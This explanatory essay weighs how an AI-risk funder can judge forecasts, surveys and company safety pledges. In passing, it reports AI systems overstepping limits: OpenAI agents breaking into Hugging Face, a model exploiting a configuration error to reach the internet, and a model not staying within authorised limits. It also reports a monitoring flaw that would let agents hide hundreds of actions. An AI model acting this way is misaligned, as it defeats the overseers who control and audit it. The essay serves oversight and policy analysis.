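The estimates can still support some conclusions. When the organisers asked where extra money and researchers should go, superforecasters and experts both gave AI priority, even though their estimates of the chance of extinction differed eightfold. The case for spending more on AI risk therefore doesn't depend on which group is right. But neither group compared specific ways of reducing that risk.

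### When a weak estimate improves a choice

A forecast can be better than whatever the foundation would use instead, which is all that defenders of estimates may ask of it, and still not change what the foundation funds. Suppose a panel predicts whether states will cooperate, and is right 60 per cent of the time both when they will and when they won't. If the staff start with a 20 per cent credence in cooperation and the panel predicts it, they should raise their credence to 27 per cent. Halt becomes a better choice than Research only at 29 per cent, so they would fund Research whatever the panel predicted. The panel would have to be right about 62 per cent of the time to affect the decision.

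If the staff had started at 27 per cent, the same panel would be worth consulting, because weak evidence can be valuable when a decision is already close. A prediction of cooperation would raise their credence to 36 per cent, and they would fund Halt. Consulting the panel would therefore raise their expected result from 3.6 to 4.3 basis points.

However, the calculation is right only if the effects in the table are correct. If staff are wrong about what their grants do in a given future, a better forecast can lead them to a worse decision. For example, if Halt adds 8 basis points in the cooperative future instead of 20, it is a worse choice than Research even when the panel predicts cooperation. Staff who still believed the figure of 20 would follow the panel and gain 2.4 basis points on average, compared with 3.6 if they ignored it.

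The staff also need a reason to believe the 60 per cent. The panel could have a track record of predicting diplomacy two years ahead, but nobody has one for predicting how grants affect the risk of catastrophe. The staff therefore can't tell how far to shrink such an estimate, or whether to trust its sign. Forecasters have underestimated AI on several tests, but AI 2027 overestimated its pace, so the errors don't run in one consistent direction that would be easy to correct.

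### Checking whether decision-makers understand the risk

If nobody can check an estimate in time, the foundation could at least examine how well its director understands her decision. In August 2026, Stephen Barrett and colleagues proposed a way to examine decision-makers' understanding when they decide whether to train or release advanced AI. They worry that companies under time pressure, with AI writing some of their safety documents, may produce convincing arguments that nobody in charge really understands.

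*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* calls for two documents. The first sets out what people need to understand: the system and its surroundings, the argument that it is safe, the decision, and why the decision was framed that way. It has to show that the argument is coherent and based on evidence, and that its simplifications are "true enough" for the purpose. It also has to explain any conflict with outside sources.

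In the second document, the decision-maker justifies her claim that her own understanding is good enough. She must be able to explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it, and revise it when the facts change. She also lists what she doesn't understand and says whether it matters.

The foundation's director could apply this to Halt. In the table, the campaign does not affect whether states cooperate, and she would have to say whether that simplification is accurate enough. If she believes the +20, she should be able to predict what governments would do in the campaign's first year and name a result that would make her lower the figure.

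Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an invented robotics company that wants to use an AI programmer, and on the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Looking for gaps in their understanding led them to change the company's safety argument and the decision. They also designed tests for decision-makers, but nobody has taken them yet. The method also can't make a bad estimate accurate. The tournament's participants spent months explaining and challenging their forecasts, which were still far apart at the end. The method would be most useful for finding a number that the director can't defend at all.

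### What evidence would settle the dispute

The next large group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Researchers will then be able to compare people's accuracy over eight years with their estimates of the risk. If the most accurate forecasters are clearly more or less worried than the rest, funders will have a reason to give their estimates extra weight. If accuracy is still unrelated to views about risk, the sceptics' case will be stronger.

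Researchers would have to use smaller cases to build a track record for forecasts of what actions will achieve. The foundation could find 20 willing ministries, choose ten at random to receive AI experts, and ask forecasters beforehand how many in each group would stop a dangerous project in an exercise. After a few dozen trials with different kinds of grant, it would know whether forecasters can tell which grants work best in the near term. If they can't, there is little reason to trust them to rank grants by their effect on the risk of catastrophe, which is harder to judge. Even if they can, a ministry's success in an exercise may not mean that the grant makes the world safer.

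## Whether reaching a near-term goal lowers the final risk

A near-term goal is worth only as much as it reduces the chance of catastrophe, and nobody can observe that reduction. If a minister stops a dangerous AI project in an exercise, for example, the foundation can record a success for Capacity. But the world is safer only if she would also stop a real project and doing so wouldn't let a more reckless one take the lead. People choosing a strategy can still ask specialists what they expect, look at what AI companies did after making safety commitments, and work out how a success might backfire.

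### A funder's doubts about its own goals

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, began supporting work on AI governance around 2015. For years it couldn't find enough good projects. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran this work, gave one reason in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021). He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced colleagues and found "very little consensus on which intermediate goals are net-positive to pursue". They didn't even agree on whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk, and he thought they might agree less than they had a few years earlier.

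One reader suggested the goal of making governments better informed about AI, which is close to Capacity's purpose. Muehlhauser answered that specialists disagreed about that goal too, although some who objected to it thought it was unimportant rather than harmful. He added that private research on such questions had usually failed to persuade anyone who didn't already share its conclusions.

MichaelStJules (2021), in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, quotes a bleaker remark by Muehlhauser, who said that whenever he looked into an AI-related project, he found it "nearly as likely to be net-negative as net-positive". If the foundation's staff took that view of Capacity, and gave it a 52 per cent chance of helping and a 48 per cent chance of doing equal harm, its expected value would fall from 3.2 basis points to about 0.13. Muehlhauser mostly ended up funding research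 and training people, which postpones the problem, because those people will eventually have to pursue some goal.

By April 2023 he was readier to choose. Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*, recommended licences for developers of the most capable models, tracking of advanced chips, compulsory reports of AI incidents, and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly, among other things. He called these personal guesses, noted that many experts opposed each of them, and warned that they could prove harmful on balance. (He also sat on Anthropic's board at the time, unpaid and without shares.)

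In the same post he reported changing his mind about another policy. A year earlier he had weakly favoured subsidies for American chip factories and AI research. He now weakly expected them to do harm, probably by bringing powerful AI sooner, and said that more analysis could change his mind back. He changed his view after reading new analyses, without waiting to see what the subsidies did. A funder following his advice would have had to reverse its policy within a year.

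His employer, Open Philanthropy, set policy goals while the disagreement continued. Its job notice for a *(Senior) Policy Advisor* lists the initial goals as transparency about the most capable AI systems, security standards, tests for national security risks and better-prepared institutions. Open Philanthropy planned to give more than $150 million a year to AI governance and policy. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen acknowledge that experts still disagree about how policies would affect the risk. They say that Open Philanthropy tests different theories, adjusts as it learns and deliberately funds people who disagree with one another. For example, groups it funded produced one paper suggesting that language models help people make biological weapons and another suggesting that they don't.

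In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney doubts that a single treaty, law or technical breakthrough will be the solution, so he is building a team at Coefficient Giving to strengthen the institutions that will have to deal with powerful AI. This is compatible with Muehlhauser's doubts, because a funder can have good reasons to act before anyone knows whether its work will reduce or increase the risk. The size of the funder's budget is not evidence either way.

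### Surveys of specialists

Open Philanthropy also commissioned a broader survey of specialists. Rethink Priorities wrote to 229 people in October and November 2022 and received 107 replies. Its report, *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, defines an intermediate goal as one that is more specific and easier to act on than "reduce existential AI accident risk", but less specific than a particular intervention. Raising literacy in sub-Saharan Africa would be an example in global health.

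The respondents said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 such goals. They also described their theories of victory, estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI and said when they expected transformative AI. The survey questions are public, but the researchers share a summary of the answers only with people who request it and accept conditions on passing it on. A member of the Rethink Priorities team later warned that the survey came before ChatGPT, which made governments much more open to new AI policies.

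In 2023, while working at Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra wanted to invite researchers to propose better ways of measuring what language models can do. She expected this work to bring superhuman AI sooner, but thought it would help more than it hurt, by convincing people that such AI was close (if it was) and by letting companies tie their precautions to measured abilities. She ran a survey because she was worried about the unilateralist's curse, in which one person goes ahead with something that most informed people would have stopped.

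Cotra wrote to 47 senior people who worked full-time on reducing AI risk, and 30 replied. She asked whether the invitation would be positive or negative, ignoring what else she could do with the money and time.

| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| Positive or lean positive | 25 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, those in favour would still have been a narrow majority of the 47. The respondents' first instincts were more mixed, with 16 in favour and 11 torn. Cotra later split the invitation in two and went ahead with both parts.

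One reader objected that an independent party should have run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, she chose whom to ask, and the replies weren't anonymous, so a respondent who hoped for a grant had a reason not to object. Still, the answers suggest that specialists can agree on whether one limited project is good or bad on balance, even if they can't agree about broad goals. They weren't very sure, though. Of the eight who let Cotra publish their answers, five only leaned positive, and one had no idea.

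### Agreeing on practices while disagreeing about strategy

The strongest agreement comes from *New Survey*, a 2023 survey by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices, and 51 replied. On average, 85.2 per cent of them agreed that companies trying to build AGI should follow a given practice, and 4.6 per cent disagreed. Ninety-eight per cent supported some practices, such as assessing a model's risks before releasing it and hiring outsiders to audit it.

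Muehlhauser, who had reported so little consensus two years earlier, was one of the respondents. He need not have changed his mind, because Schuett and colleagues asked a different kind of question, about what companies already building AGI should do. A person can want those companies to test their models and also think that nobody should be building AGI, or that a funder has better uses for its money than promoting tests. Two people can also support the same practice but expect it to lead to opposite outcomes.

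| Practice that both support | What one of them expects | What the other expects |
|---|---|---|
| Companies test models for dangerous abilities | A failed test will persuade governments to halt development | A series of passed tests will persuade governments not to |
| Companies pause if a model is dangerous enough | Competitors will be shamed into pausing too | Less careful competitors will take the lead |
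| Companies protect their models from spies | Fewer dangerous groups will get hold of them | Rival states will race harder to build their own |

The wording also left room for disagreement. The experts endorsed pausing if a company found "sufficiently dangerous" abilities, and restrictions that were "appropriate", without having to say which abilities or restrictions would qualify. One expert might want a pause when a model can help a student make a nerve agent, while another might want one only when it can escape from its developer.

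Support was weakest for practices that affect competition. The five practices with the lowest average agreement included telling rival companies before a release, letting rivals' researchers examine a model, and not releasing models much more capable than any that exist. Disagreement was highest about the last, at 16.2 per cent, which is also the closest to the old dispute about speed. Experts at AI companies agreed with the practices more than experts at universities did. The company experts may know better what is feasible, or they may prefer measures that let their companies carry on.

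### What AI companies did with their commitments

Anthropic once pledged to do something much like the pause the experts endorsed. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle increasingly dangerous models, included a commitment to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

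A funder whose near-term goal was to get such pledges from leading companies could have counted Anthropic's as a success until then. But Anthropic made the promise unilaterally and could withdraw it the same way, so the pledge didn't bind the company when keeping it would have been hardest. Whether dropping the pledge raised the risk of catastrophe depends on what competitors would have done, which nobody can observe. Keeping it may have been dangerous if a less careful company would have overtaken Anthropic during a pause, but dropping it probably did harm if competitors would have copied it.

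Later the same year, companies slowed down anyway. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the break-in and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. A written threshold may therefore have influenced the decision. But the break-in had already embarrassed the company, and nobody can tell whether OpenAI would have paused because of the threshold alone.

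In September, another OpenAI model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI itself decided when to pause training and when it was safe to resume.

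Anthropic slowed its development of new models in November, nine months after dropping its pledge and 11 days after its shares began trading. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of the next one by six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, he also promised to extend the delay in January if progress was unsatisfactory.

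Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause and then paused. These events are too few to support a general rule, but they suggest that a funder shouldn't use the number of written pledges to predict what companies will do. The pauses show that companies will make real sacrifices when their leaders are worried enough, but not that a company would stop for as long as safety required, least of all if a competitor kept going.

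The effect on the final risk is even less certain. The earlier example of a slowdown assumed a 1 per cent monthly chance of catastrophe during 18 dangerous months. If the same danger continued through six extra weeks, safety work done in that time would have to lower the later monthly chance to about 0.92 per cent to leave the total risk unchanged. A smaller improvement would be enough if the models in use during the delay are much safer than their successor. Outsiders can count the weeks, and they know that Anthropic moved dozens of employees to safety work, but they can't measure the monthly chance of catastrophe during the delay or after it.

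Laws are harder to withdraw than pledges, but their effects can still be unknown when they pass. New York's RAISE Act requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so a campaigner who worked for it has reached her near-term goal but can't yet know what it will achieve. Counting reported incidents won't show whether the law works, because the number could rise if AI became more dangerous or if companies became more honest. Outside testers could learn more by comparing the safeguards of developers just large enough for the law to cover with those of developers slightly too small, before and after it takes effect. If the covered developers' safeguards improved more, the law would probably be the reason.

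### When a success makes AI arrive sooner

Cotra expected her project to speed up AI, because better measurements can attract investors and help developers improve their models. Money for safety research can also speed up AI. Muehlhauser warns that if governments fund alignment research without specifying the right kinds, they may widen the gap between what AI can do and what people can make safe.

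Tests that bring dangerous AI closer may still be worth running. In an invented example, a set of tests brings it a month closer, which lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 1 basis point. The tests also have a 20 per cent chance of prompting a precaution that raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 10 basis points. On balance, they raise it by 1 basis point. If they had less than a 10 per cent chance of prompting the precaution, they would do more harm than good. Cotra's supporters and critics could therefore count how often a worrying test result led companies to delay a release or add a safeguard, and how often developers used the test to train a better model.

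The same dispute surrounds Anthropic as a whole. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI. His company pursues what he calls a race to the top, showing that responsible practices are possible and giving others reasons to copy them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also races to build superintelligence, and so draws competitors into both races. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low.

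Amodei gives an example from recruitment to show that other companies copy good practices. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. This is evidence of copying, though it comes from the head of Anthropic. Judging the whole trade-off would also require knowing how much sooner competitors' models arrived because of Anthropic, and there is no similar industry without Anthropic to compare.

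The foundation could run a better comparison for Capacity. If it ran the trial with 20 ministries, its staff could also check whether the ten that received experts later supported more subsidies for AI development than the other ten. That would give some evidence of whether expertise leads governments to join the race, which would turn Capacity's benefit in future 3 into a loss.

### False assurance

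Nate Soares told Cotra that he had no idea whether her project was good or bad. He thought tests might well fail to measure the real problems and give people a false sense of security. Even if the tests did reveal a danger, he thought people might well still have no workable plan.

A test that catches some dangerous models can still increase harm if a company stops watching the models that pass. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a company watches all 100 and contains half of the dangerous ones, so five cause harm. The company then adopts a test that catches 4 of the 10 and never raises a false alarm, and it stops watching the models that pass. Now six cause harm. Relying on the test makes the company safer only if the test catches more than half of the dangerous models.

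One could reply that the company should keep watching, in which case only three would cause harm. Outsiders could find out whether companies relax after a good result by comparing how much they monitor a model before and after it passes.

One of Anthropic's near-term goals shows how hard it is to interpret a good result. In February 2026, the company set out to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match the combined efforts of hundreds of outsiders the company pays to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic judged its own success, though it used a real benchmark, comparing its automated system with the outsiders' results between April and September. But it wants to stay ahead of state-backed attackers,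 and a system that matches the outsiders may not match those attackers.

Outside checks can reduce this problem. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several new weaknesses. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. In monitoring's defence, the reviewers found this weakness because there was a monitoring system to examine. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. They or others could measure how far a monitoring system can be trusted by secretly planting harmful actions and counting how many it catches.

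### Displacing better measures

A grant can succeed and still leave the world worse off than another use of the money. At the starting credences, the foundation would add 3.2 basis points by funding Capacity, but 3.6 by funding Research instead. Cotra told her respondents to ignore such alternatives, so their 25 favourable answers don't take them into account. One of those who favoured the project thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that she had something better to do. Soares would have preferred efforts to put hard limits on AI's abilities straight away.

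Displacement could matter more in politics, where a weak measure may use up the public's attention. In September 2026, Anthropic and other leading companies signed an agreement with President Trump to police themselves, which legislators could take as a reason not to pass a law. Defenders of voluntary measures answer that such measures give legislators something to build on. The agreement also hasn't stopped Amodei from asking for more. In November, according to Scripps News, he called for compulsory testing by government agencies or independent organisations, and for risk assessments that cover the models companies use internally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also plans a policy on how fast AI research should go.

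People will be able to see whether Congress and the states pass stricter laws in the next few years, and whether opponents of those laws cite the agreement, but they won't know what legislators would have done without it. Researchers could get closer to an answer by surveying legislators, reminding a random half of them about the agreement before asking whether they support a binding law, and comparing the two groups' support.

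### Lowering one risk and raising another

Some people worry most about s-risks, which are possible futures with suffering on an astronomical scale. MichaelStJules argued that much AI safety work could make these more likely. An AI system that wiped out humanity and was indifferent to conscious minds might leave a universe with little suffering. If safety researchers prevent that, people or more human-like AI systems may survive and create vast numbers of minds, some in terrible conditions.

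In the same thread, a defender of safety research compared designing an AI system's goals to throwing darts. The bullseye is a good future, the rest of the board is terrible futures that resemble what people wanted, and missing the board means a future with no minds. Suppose the good future is worth 10 points, a terrible one −5, and one with no minds 0.

| Aim | Bullseye | Rest of the board | Off the board | Average score |
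|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2% | 8% | 90% | −0.2 |
| Moderate | 10% | 40% | 50% | −1 |
| Good | 60% | 40% | 0% | +4 |

On these invented figures, improving the aim makes things worse at first and better later. The defender accepted that this could happen but thought developers would hit the board even without help from safety researchers, since every company wants its AI to do roughly what it asks. In that case, better aim would mostly move darts towards the bullseye. MichaelStJules wasn't convinced that it would reduce the suffering even then.

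The defender also thought it was too pessimistic to say that nobody can tell whether planning helps. If two equally skilled teams play an unfamiliar board game and only one reads the rules first, that team is more likely to win, even though it has had no feedback. He recommended looking for the specific danger in each project and changing the project to remove it. He believed that most technical safety research was harmless on any reasonable view, but wouldn't have been surprised if governance projects were ambiguous much more often. MichaelStJules replied that even publishing a useful idea could divert attention from risks that matter more. No observation available now would settle their disagreement, because it concerns minds that don't yet exist.

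Other trade-offs are easier to check. Muehlhauser wants governments to track advanced chips, because developers could otherwise evade every other rule by using undeclared computers. The economist Tyler Cowen objected that security features on chips, which Muehlhauser also recommends, would drive a lot of activity underground. They disagree partly about whether such controls would let governments see more or less of the world's AI development. Manufacturers know how many advanced chips they make, so a government could compare that number with the number it can locate, before the controls begin and again two years later.
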